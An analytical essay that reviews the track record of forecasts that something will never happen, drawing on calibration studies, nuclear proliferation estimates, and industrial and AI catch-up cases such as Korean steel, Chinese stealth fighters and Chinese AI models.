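Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they did not mean anything milder than a 90% success rate, and so were hugely overconfident. His evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the likelier list a chance above 83%.

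This result gives skeptics only limited support. Someone who had answered "not by 2000" to all 100 forecasts would have been right about 55 times, but wrong about four out of five forecasts in computers and communications. The 55 also include things that were merely late. We cannot yet score an answer of "never" in the same way, because many of those cases are still open.

The score also depends heavily on the judges. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed the forecasts, with four to ten judging each one. They could give partial credit, and a forecast counted as entirely true if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system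 in use. Kott and Perconti call the overall accuracy "quite high". They also found that accuracy differed greatly between forecasts about information technology and those about physical effects such as weapons, which is roughly the same split as in Albright's results.

Some of Kott and Perconti's choices favored the forecasters, such as accepting a prototype from anywhere in the world and leaving out statements too vague to check. But they also worked against the forecasters by turning statements that a technology might be available if research went well into flat statements that it would be available by 2020. The paper also appeared two years before that date, so some of the misses could still have come true in time.

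Fye and coworkers used a much stricter method in a 2013 study, which Kott and Perconti summarize. They counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen between years seven and thirteen. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, compared with 14% of those that looked further ahead. Under this rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives too early, just as it does if the technology never arrives.

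The engineer Dan Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their records. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil claims 86%. An article that repeats his claim counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". Luu got 7% by checking the list of predictions that the article cited. Luu's standard may be too strict, but the gap between 7% and 86% for the same forecaster shows that an accuracy figure means little without the scoring rule.

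### The missing sample of "never"

Each of these reviews mostly scores predictions that something will happen. Nobody seems to have published a review of a representative sample of impossibility claims. A researcher could produce one by reading, for example, every issue of an engineering journal from 1950, recording each claim that a technology or country would never do something, turning it into a milestone, and counting how many claims had failed by 1960, 1980 and 2000. The sample would need to include the dull claims that nobody has quoted since.

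Three scraps of evidence come close:

- Kahn and Wiener added a list of ten radical possibilities and said that they did not believe any of them would occur "by the year 2000, or perhaps ever". Muehlhauser quotes the sentence but does not score the list, and ten cases would not settle much anyway.
- In 1981 researchers set out 18 scenarios for mental health care, with predictions that nine would occur and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right by 2011. They do not say how the five errors were divided, so anywhere from none to five of the nine "will not" predictions failed.
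- Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, which Caplan earned mainly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

Caplan's record makes people who say "it won't happen" look best, but it is also the least representative. He picks which predictions to bet against, so his score measures how well he picks. Luu also added him to the comparison from memory, as someone with a good record, and admits that this introduces biases. Lists of famous errors are biased in the opposite direction, because they include only predictions that failed.

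### What happens to events that experts call impossible

There is no proper sample of "never" predictions, so the nearest substitute is to take all the events that a group of people rated very unlikely and count how many happened. Tetlock did this in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, using 82,361 probability estimates he collected over about twenty years from 284 experts on politics and economics. Epstein reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway. Of the events they called certain, more than a quarter did not happen (27%, according to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*).

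In a larger survey, reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to judge the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. They made over 63,000 judgments, most as percentages and some in the words that US intelligence agencies use for probability.

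| Who judged | What they said | How often it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | impossible or nearly so | 15% |
| Tetlock's experts | certain | about 73% |
| Friedman's officials | 10% | 32% |
| Friedman's officials | 90% | 57% |
| Friedman's officials, in words | "remote chance" | 12% |
| Friedman's officials, in words | "almost certain" | 68% |

In every pair the errors are larger at the confident "yes" end. Friedman tested for this bias toward "yes" by giving half of the officials a statement and the other half its reverse, for example that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If so, "Varenia will never build a jet engine" may win more agreement than it deserves because it is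 the statement people were asked to judge. It's worth also asking, as a separate question, how likely Varenia is to succeed.

Friedman also tested whether a warning could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent an average of two minutes reading a text which explained that earlier participants had been far too confident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less extreme answers. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The group that read the text scored 0.274 and the others 0.291, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The improvement was useful for so little reading, but the officials who read the text still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would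 have scored 0.250.

### How far these figures carry over to "never"

Friedman's 32% is not the chance that a claim of "never" will fail, because most of his questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials answered quickly and had little at stake, and Friedman says the results measure intuition. They were even more overconfident on the forecasts he included, though he cautions that those questions may just have been harder. People who take longer can do much better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

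The 32% also depends on which statements were in the survey. If Friedman had added a hundred absurd ones, officials would have correctly rated them very unlikely and looked better calibrated. He advises readers to treat an outcome that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may be good advice for questions like his, but 40% would be far too high for the chance that someone will build a perpetual motion machine.

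Tetlock's 15% has a similar weakness. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts usually divided ten points among three outcomes, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position after an election. He reports Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the answers restricted, so experts could not earn credit for knowing, for example, that an economy would not grow by a million percent next year. If easier questions had been included, fewer than 15% of the "impossible" events would have happened.

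The time limits have the opposite effect, because a claim of "never" has much longer to fail than most of the book's forecasts. According to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the book mainly covered events in the next one, three or five years, apart from side projects such as some 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons.

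LeCompte reports, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, that forecasters generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Some of the events that experts called impossible but that happened must therefore have been cases where things stayed as they were, such as a government surviving when an expert was sure it would fall. An impossibility claim about a country or a technology is nearly always a prediction that the status quo will continue, so it may fail less often than the 15% figure suggests, at least over a few years.

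These figures are more useful for measuring how much an expert's "impossible" should move a forecast. One of Tetlock's three outcomes had to happen, so an outcome picked at random would come true a third of the time, at odds of 1 to 2. Those the experts called impossible came true 15% of the time, at odds of about 1 to 5.7. The word "impossible" therefore cut the odds by a factor of almost three, so Evans is too sweeping when he denies that such statements have any predictive value. "Remote chance" did better in Friedman's survey, cutting the odds by a factor of about seven if half of his statements were true.

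If an expert says that Varenia cannot do it, the 40% base rate from the jet-engine example falls to about 19% with a factor of three, and to about 8% with a factor of seven. The cut should be larger for a metallurgist who has worked inside the Varenian program and can name the obstacle than for a regular television guest, especially since LeCompte reports that the forecasters who appeared most in the media also tended to be the most overconfident. The base rate matters at least as much. If the right one were 80%, as it was for countries that already made aircraft, the same claim from the same expert would leave Varenia with a chance of between 35% and 59%.

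## Comparing like with like: forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons

For claims about countries, the closest thing to a fair sample comes from forecasts about nuclear weapons. Since the late 1950s, government analysts and outside experts have gone through lists of countries and written down which ones would build a bomb and which would not. They did this before anyone knew the outcome, and they covered dull cases such as Norway and Belgium as well as famous ones. Most of the outcomes are also easy to check, because countries usually announce themselves with a test explosion. (Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, is the main exception.)

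### How many countries would get the bomb

In March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to the Medford Mail Tribune (1963). China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel had a working weapon by 1967 and India tested a device in 1974, so the actual count was six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

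Kennedy was drawing on a secret memo from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, whose estimates appear in Lavoy (2004), *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara estimated how many years each country was from a first test and, separately, how strongly its government wanted the bomb. The table lists the countries without the bomb for which he gave a figure.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
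|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | no bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | no bomb |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | working weapon by 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no bomb |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | no bomb |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no bomb |
| Egypt | over 10 | moderate to high | no bomb |
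| Brazil | over 10 | low | no bomb |

McNamara's motivation ratings predicted which countries would build a bomb better than his ability ratings did. Canada ranked second only to China in ability but never built one. Of the three countries he rated above "moderate" in motivation, two built a bomb. Of the other seven, only India did, and McNamara had noted that its interest would depend on China.

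Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveys six decades of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and outside experts. He concludes that most predicted far more spread than occurred, and that the outside experts were further off than the agencies. He attributes much of the early error to the assumption that technology, rather than intent, drives a country to build the bomb. In 1960, for example, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to make atomic weapons. Canada was already a counterexample, since a 1962 book by Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged that it could have built a bomb from 1957.

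Beaton became much gloomier after the Chinese test. In 1966 he named 24 countries that could join the nuclear powers by 1995, and only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built a bomb. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and only the same two did so.

However, Yusuf also found that the lists of suspects, though much too long, included every country that did get the bomb. Predicting that a country would not build a bomb was therefore very safe if no serious forecaster suspected it.

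One defense of the forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread quickly is that governments acted on them. In 1963, while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful". Governments agreed to a partial ban later that year and to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Lavoy gives US policy much of the credit for the slower spread that followed. This defense may apply to Kennedy, but not to forecasters who thought a country wanted the bomb when it did not. American intelligence analysts often made that mistake in the 1950s and had largely stopped by 1960, before either treaty.

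### American estimates from 1957 to 1966

The evidence for that improvement comes from *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021), which scored US judgments about whether foreign countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so, usually within ten years. The judgments come from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies. Miller could score 199 of them and set aside another 54 as too vague because they used words like "could" or "might". Close to 80% of the 199 were right.

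The average hides a large change between 1958 and 1960. The first five rows of this table come from Miller's *Online Appendix* or follow directly from it. The last row shows how often someone who always answered "no" would have been right.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a country would seek the bomb | 32 | 51 |
| Share of these that were right | 44% | 84% |
| Predictions that a country would not | 11 | 105 |
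| Share of these that were right | 64% | 88% |
| All predictions that were right | 49% | 87% |
| Score for always answering "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the 1950s the analysts would have done better if they had always answered "no". They repeatedly predicted that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek the bomb. From 1960 they made such predictions much less often, and did more than 20 points better than they would have by always answering "no". Their "yes" predictions improved even more than their "no" predictions, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

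Miller attributes the improvement in the estimates to learning from early failures, and tests several other explanations. American spy satellites, which began flying in 1959, do not explain it well, because they mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved, and a photograph of a reactor does not show what a government intends to do with it. The improvement also appears when Miller compares earlier and later estimates for the same country, so it did not come simply from the countries on the list becoming easier to judge.

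The timing suggests that the analysts dropped one bad assumption, that countries able to build nuclear weapons would do so, instead of getting slowly better at many things. The share they got right went from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960, with no estimate in between, and then stayed above 80%. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) includes the estimates themselves. In 1957 the analysts thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would get nuclear weapons over the next decade. By June 1963 they expected more countries to become able to build them, but wrote that "there will not be widespread proliferation".

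The 199 judgments provide less evidence than 199 independent tests would, because eight countries account for 119 of them, and analysts who correctly concluded that West Germany would not get nuclear weapons were counted as correct each time they repeated it. The figures still help in judging claims that something will never happen. Analysts gave an event no chance on 36 occasions, and three of those events (8%) happened. Of the events that Tetlock's experts called impossible, 15% happened, but three events are too few to conclude much from the difference.

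### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Ten years is a short test of "never", but a side project in Tetlock's research on expert judgment covered up to 25. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked people how likely various countries were to get nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 2022 they scored the answers. A country counted only if it had officially declared that it had nuclear weapons and had carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. This excluded Israel's undeclared arsenal, and India, which had tested a device in 1974, did not yet count when the forecasts were made.

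The researchers left out countries like Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy. Each of their two lists had 21 candidates (20 countries, plus terrorist groups as a single entry) that had a weapons program, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. Over the 25-year periods, 5 of the 42 entries got nuclear weapons, a base rate of 12%. The five were India, which was only on the first list, and Pakistan and North Korea, which were counted twice because they were on both.

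| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above 50% that turned out wrong | 15 of 66 (23%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Forecasts below 50% that turned out wrong | 18 of 792 (2%) | 65 of 1,711 (4%) |
| Average 25-year forecast for countries that did test | 72% | 52% |
| Average 25-year forecast for countries that did not | 9% | 13% |

The specialists' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 96% of cases and the others' in 94%, only slightly better than the roughly 92% that always answering "no" would have scored. The averages in the last two rows are more impressive, because both groups gave much higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test than to those that didn't. The specialists distinguished between the two more sharply.

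Forecasts that a country probably would test a nuclear weapon were wrong far more often than forecasts that it probably would not, mostly because tests are rare. The difference still matters to someone weighing an expert's opinion. When a specialist in this study gave a country less than a 50% chance of testing, the country tested only about one time in 44.

Even so, the study provides little evidence about flat claims of "never", because a forecast of zero could mean "impossible" or "perhaps one in thirty". Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round down if they felt the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all judgments were zero, a figure that seems to include a second set of questions on changes to national borders.

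The sample was also small, with 13 participants in 1988 (four of them specialists) and 34 in 1997 (11 specialists). Participants classed themselves as specialists based on their own work, and they spent about a minute on each country. The finding that specialists gave higher forecasts for countries that tested is based on only three countries. Specialists did no better than anyone else on the border questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while nobody has equally good principles for predicting secessions.

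One of the 1997 forecasters gave a short explanation that proved very accurate. The forecaster wrote that many states could build the bomb but powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

### Too many suspects, too little warning

The forecasts discussed so far mostly expected too many countries to get nuclear weapons, but the political scientist Alex Bollfrass reports the opposite error in intelligence estimates. Bollfrass spent several years in archives comparing what American, British, and East and West German agencies believed about foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. The American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time and the German ones about half the time, according to his 2018 article for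 Good Authority. Since the 1960s, however, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

If 5% of estimates were wrong, for example, about 4.5% would be too low and 0.5% too high. Bollfrass does not say how many estimates were counted, and many easy judgments about countries that were doing very little probably raise the success rate.

The two errors are compatible because they concern different questions. Kennedy, Beaton and the analysts of 1957 were mostly wrong about how many countries would make a serious attempt, while the agencies that Bollfrass studied were mostly wrong about how far the countries that did try had got. In the earlier formula, forecasters set P(serious attempt) too high for most countries and P(success by a given date) too low for the few determined ones. Four cases test this explanation.

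**China.** In 1957 US analysts thought China would need major foreign help to make even one weapon within ten years. By 1960 they knew it was getting Soviet help and expected a test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962, after that help had ended, they moved the date back, possibly to several years after 1963. China tested in October 1964, within the range they had given in 1960. The analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have ready before 1966 and thought more likely in 1968 or 1969. As with the Soviet bomb, they overestimated how much a shortage would delay a determined government.

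In 1966 analysts named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want the bomb in the next decade, but judged that all three would need "substantial outside help". South Africa built six weapons largely on its own. Pakistan did get help, partly through the import network run by A.Q. Khan. British and American intelligence watched Khan from the start of his career as an importer but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass found that agencies generally did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, though one might expect foreign purchases to make a program easier to follow.

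**North Korea's long-range missiles.** Forecasts of when North Korea would have these missiles erred in both directions. The Cato Institute's *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* reports that in 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that any of several hostile states could threaten the United States with missiles within five years of deciding to. North Korea first flew a missile of intercontinental range in July 2017, 19 years later. It is hard to say whether the commission was wrong, because outsiders cannot tell when North Korea decided to build one. According to a press report that Bollfrass discusses, officials told President Trump that his administration would have at least four years to stop such a missile, but North Korea flew several in his first year. It has since tested larger ones, including a solid-fuel model in October 2024. It fired that one almost straight up, so North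 Korea has shown the range but not that a warhead would survive a normal flight to an American city.

**Iran.** The CIA listed Iran among its ten candidates in 1975, and Iran had still not tested a bomb when Tetlock and colleagues closed their study in 2022. They considered it the only country on their lists that had come close enough for a different outcome to be plausible. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. US intelligence had said that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Forecasts for Iran since then have to treat ability and intent separately, because the bombing could have reduced its ability to build a weapon while making its leaders more determined to have one.

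China and Pakistan fit the explanation well, North Korea's missiles fit it only at short range, and Iran shows that a country can stay close to building a bomb for years. Israel and Iraq are exceptions. In December 1964 the CIA thought Israel had probably decided against nuclear weapons, but Israel had one less than three years later, so forecasters sometimes missed a serious attempt altogether. In 2003 the American government greatly overestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

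Nuclear programs can be slow even though forecasters often underestimate their progress. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, points out that later programs have failed more often than early ones, and that those that succeeded took longer. A program that has been running for twenty years can be two years from a bomb when an agency thinks it is five years away. Forecasters should therefore leave more room for an early success than the visible shortages suggest, mainly for countries already known to be seeking nuclear weapons.

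### The same question with five base rates

The share of countries that got the bomb varies from 5% to 40% depending on which countries go into the reference class.

| Reference class | Cases | Got the bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members, up to 2010 (Pelopidas) | 192 | 10 | 5% |
| Plausible candidates, over 25 years (Tetlock and colleagues) | 42 | 5 | 12% |
| States that ever engaged in nuclear activity, up to 2010 (Pelopidas) | 39 | 10 | 26% |
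| States able to build a bomb, up to 2012 (Fuhrmann and Tkach) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Candidates with an active weapons program, over 25 years | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The last row uses the five countries that Tetlock and colleagues give as examples of ongoing programs: North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. Two of the five (40%), North Korea and Pakistan, tested a nuclear weapon. None of the six countries that the researchers name as having abandoned a program did. The 40% is only a rough guide, because it rests on five cases and the researchers described these groups after the outcomes were known.

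The rows also cover different lengths of time. Most countries in the first row had decades to build a bomb, while those in the second had 25 years. A forecaster who uses a figure from the table has to adjust it for the period their claim covers.

Being able to build a bomb raises the rate at which states get one by less than one might expect. About a third of the states that could build a bomb did so, and some of them had developed the ability because they wanted one. Pelopidas notes that among states that gave up their nuclear activity, more did so after acquiring a research reactor than before. He also argues that experts remember the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb but forget those that surprised them by stopping. By his count, 28 of the 39 states in the third row gave up, almost three times as many as succeeded.

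Whether a country has an active program is the most informative fact about it, but programs are often secret. Sweden ran a covert weapons research program, and the CIA's view of Israel in late 1964 would have put it in the wrong class. A forecaster who cannot tell which class a country belongs to can weight the forecast for each class by its probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a country has a secret program. If a country with a program has a 40% chance of testing within 25 years and a country without one has a 2% chance, the forecast is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 13%. If inspectors then find evidence that raises the chance of a program to 90%, the forecast rises to about 36%, even though the country's technical ability has not changed.

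## Forecasts that a country could not catch up in industry and science

A government that wants nuclear weapons can build a few at any cost, and it doesn't have to sell them. Catching up in industry usually means making a product in quantity, at a price other people will pay, while the leading firms keep improving theirs. Analysts kept lists of countries that might build the bomb, but nobody kept similar lists for industrial catch-up. The cases below are mostly famous, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they do show which reasons for predicting "never" were sound.

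### Feeding India

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich quotes an expert, Raymond Ewell, as saying that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. The words are often attributed to Ehrlich himself. Ewell went on to say that new techniques take time to learn, but that India could do it by 2000 and maybe by 1990. Ehrlich was more pessimistic, writing that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation "who thinks India will be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever".

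Ehrlich also quoted Louis Bean, who had studied 18 years of Indian grain harvests. Bean thought the current 93 to 95 million tons was the maximum, and gave odds of two to one that output would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested 108 million tonnes in 1970-71, according to the Indian government. Its *Economic Survey 2009-10* shows net grain imports falling from 10.3 million tonnes in 1966 to 2.0 million in 1971, and a small net export in 1972.

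Ehrlich was therefore right about 1971, by a single year, and wrong about "if ever". But imports climbed back to 7.5 million tonnes in 1975. India became a small net exporter from 1978 to 1980, and the government dates self-sufficiency to the 1980s. Net exports also don't mean that everyone had enough to eat. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* puts the population at 548 million in 1971 and 683 million in 1981. Dividing the survey's figures for available grain by these numbers gives about 172 kilograms a person in 1971 and 167 in 1981, so India fed 135 million more people roughly as well as before, but no better.

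In 1967, three economists drew the opposite conclusion from the same harvests. In the U.S. Department of Agriculture report *Accelerating India's Food Grain Production, 1967-68 to 1970-71*, they judged growth of 5% a year "well within reach". They pointed out that India had just had its two worst consecutive drought years of the century. Before the droughts, output had been growing by about 2.7% a year. Fertilizer use had since tripled in two years, and farmers had begun planting new high-yielding varieties. The economists calculated their forecast by multiplying the extra inputs by the yields that each had produced in tests and in farmers' fields.

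They estimated the 1967-68 harvest at 93.6 million tonnes. Growth of 5% a year for three years would bring that to 108.4 million, almost exactly what India harvested in 1970-71. Good weather helped, since the next two harvests were smaller. Still, their method was better than Bean's in one way, because it took into account what farmers were about to use as well as what they had grown. Ehrlich also knew about the new varieties, but wrote that nobody could yet evaluate their potential.

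### Lending for Korean steel

In the early 1960s South Korea planned an integrated steelworks, which turns ore into finished steel, with a capacity of 300,000 tons a year. The World Bank and other lenders thought this too ambitious. According to The Korea Times (2011), they believed that Koreans would not be able to master the technology and that the home market was too small. In 1967 a consortium of Western firms agreed to build a larger steelworks if it could raise the loans. The World Bank replied that the project was premature and not economically feasible, according to The Korea Times (2010).

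*Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009) dates the Bank's negative report to 1968 and lists what Korea lacked: capital, technology, iron ore, coal and a large domestic market. According to *The POSCO Industries* (Kang, 2002), the Bank wanted Korea to develop an engineering industry first. The US aid agency feared a glut of steel and suggested a smaller plant that either used electric furnaces or rolled imported slabs.

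The consortium's contract lapsed in April 1969. Korea turned to Japan, began building at Pohang a year later and finished the first phase in July 1973, with a capacity of 1.03 million tons. Capacity reached 9.1 million tons in the early 1980s.

The steelworks that succeeded differed from the one the lenders had turned down. According to a review for the Japanese aid agency JICA, UN and Japanese evaluators found it more economical to build a million tons of capacity at once than to reach 500,000 in two steps. Japan's fund for settling claims from its colonial rule provided $77 million of the $168 million in foreign money for the first phase, partly as grants and partly as loans at 3.5% interest. The Korean government paid for the port, railway and water supply. The lenders may have been right that the original plan would not be profitable on commercial terms, but they wrongly assumed that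 the terms were fixed.

They were more clearly wrong about the technology, which Japanese steelmakers agreed to teach. By 1979 the company, now called POSCO, had sent 1,513 employees abroad for training. Lee and Lee report that POSCO needed 32.65 hours of work per ton of steel shipped in 1975 and 9.62 in 1984, while Japan's figure fell from 10.8 to 6.5. Korean suppliers provided 12.5% of the equipment for the first phase at Pohang and 63% for the last phase of a second works, finished in 1992. POSCO built that second works almost unaided, according to *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks*.

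### Chinese stealth fighters

In July 2009 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, told the Economic Club of Chicago that China was "projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020" and only "a handful" by 2025. Fifth-generation fighters, the newest kind, are designed to be hard to see on radar. Gates gave no technical reason for the forecast. He was defending his decision to stop buying the American F-22 after 187 aircraft, and the forecast helped his case by suggesting that a Chinese threat was still distant.

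The forecast also changed from one speech to the next. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo* reports that in June he had predicted "a few hundred" Chinese stealth aircraft by 2025. In April he had cited intelligence that China would have an operational stealth fighter around 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of none that year.

China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. Two days before the flight, Gates admitted that China "may be somewhat further ahead" than US intelligence had predicted. But he told reporters, including one from The Washington Times (2011), that he had only meant there would be a vast disparity in the number of deployed aircraft. That was a different and safer claim than "no fifth-generation aircraft". The speech was also wrong about the American side. It projected nearly 1,100 American fifth-generation fighters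 by 2020, but delays to the F-35 left the real number well short.

A few weeks later, Gates gave senators a new estimate of perhaps 50 Chinese stealth fighters by 2020 and "maybe a couple of hundred" by 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This was much closer to what happened. He also said the J-20 had flown at most about a year earlier than expected. One year hardly explains raising the estimate from zero to 50, so the original forecast had probably left too little room for error. There had also been a public hint later in 2009, when the deputy commander of China's air force said on television that a new fighter would match or exceed the best then flying, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted at the time.

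### Chinese AI models

In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build a serious foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose system behind ChatGPT. Altman said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at building such models, but that they should try anyway. Later retellings often left out the budget and the encouragement.

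The best-known rebuttal came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The release showed that a firm outside the United States could come close to the leaders. The cost figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it doesn't show that a $10 million company could have done the same.

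How close depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind the best American ones since 2023, on an index combining many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind the best closed ones, same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

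The first two rows come from the research group Epoch AI. Its second comparison includes models from any country, as long as anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The best of these models are now Chinese. The other two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests at an earlier date. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

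yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, tracks the lag over time by finding the first closed model with the same score as each new open one. By this measure DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap in the series, even though it was the model that people held up against Altman. The gap later narrowed to between two and three and a half months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on one independent index, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reported. On Moonshot's own choice of 35 tests, it beat the top-ranked model on 12.

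Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, citing a Stanford report. This is compatible with a lag of several months, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading American companies have built but not released.

The claim that China "cannot catch up" in AI could therefore mean that it will never match what the best American model can do today, or that it will never take the lead. The record suggests that a Chinese model will probably match today's best American model within a year. China had not taken the lead on Epoch's index, although it lagged by only a few months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

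### Catch-up that failed or is unfinished

Soviet computing shows how a follower can stay behind when its target moves quickly. Soviet engineers built a working electronic computer by 1951, only a few years after the first British and American ones, and designed capable machines of their own in the 1960s. At the end of that decade, the government decided to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had gone on sale in 1964. The first of these computers appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/370. The copies ran useful programs, but each generation began years behind IBM's, and the gap was wide when the Soviet Union broke up.

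From the 1970s Brazil protected its computer industry by reserving the domestic market for small computers for Brazilian firms, and a 1984 law extended the policy for eight years. Local companies learned to make computers, so a forecast that Brazil could not build one would have been wrong. But their customers paid far more than buyers abroad for older technology, and the government let the policy lapse in 1992. In the same period the Brazilian firm Embraer succeeded in selling airliners abroad. It bought its engines and much of its electronics from foreign suppliers, and foreign airlines could refuse its planes if they were not good enough.

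The C919, a Chinese competitor to the Boeing 737, entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American company, and the Chinese engine meant to replace them was still in testing in 2025. China already makes engines for its J-20 fighter, but an airline would lose money on an engine that needs the frequent overhauls an air force can accept. China can buy finished airliner engines but not the methods for making their hottest parts, a problem it also has with the machines that make the most advanced chips. In 2025 the United States briefly suspended exports of the C919's engines, which gave China more reason to finish its own.

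### Forecasts of overtaking

People who predicted that a country would soon pass the leader have a poor record too. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to overtake the United States in output per person by 1970. In that year's edition of his textbook, *Economics*, the American economist Paul Samuelson thought the total Soviet economy might overtake the American one between 1984 and 1997. In the 1980 edition he changed the dates to 2002 and 2012. Herman Kahn suggested in 1970 that Japan's economy might match America's by about 2000. Measured in dollars, Japan's economy reached roughly 70% of the American total in 1995 and has since fallen below 20%.

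China is the latest example. In 2021 the Japan Center for Economic Research expected its GDP to pass America's in 2033. A year later the center saw no crossing before 2035, the last year of its forecast, as UnHerd (2022) recounted. A little arithmetic shows why such dates are fragile:

years to overtake ≈ ln(leader's size ÷ follower's size) ÷ difference in growth rates

In 2021 China's GDP in dollars was about three-quarters of America's, so it had to grow by a third relative to America's to catch up. If it grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster from then on, it would overtake in 12 years, in 2033. With a one-point difference it would take 29 years, and with no difference it would never happen. These growth rates are in dollars, so a weaker currency or lower prices in China can also erase its growth advantage. By 2024 the ratio of China's GDP to America's had fallen below two-thirds.

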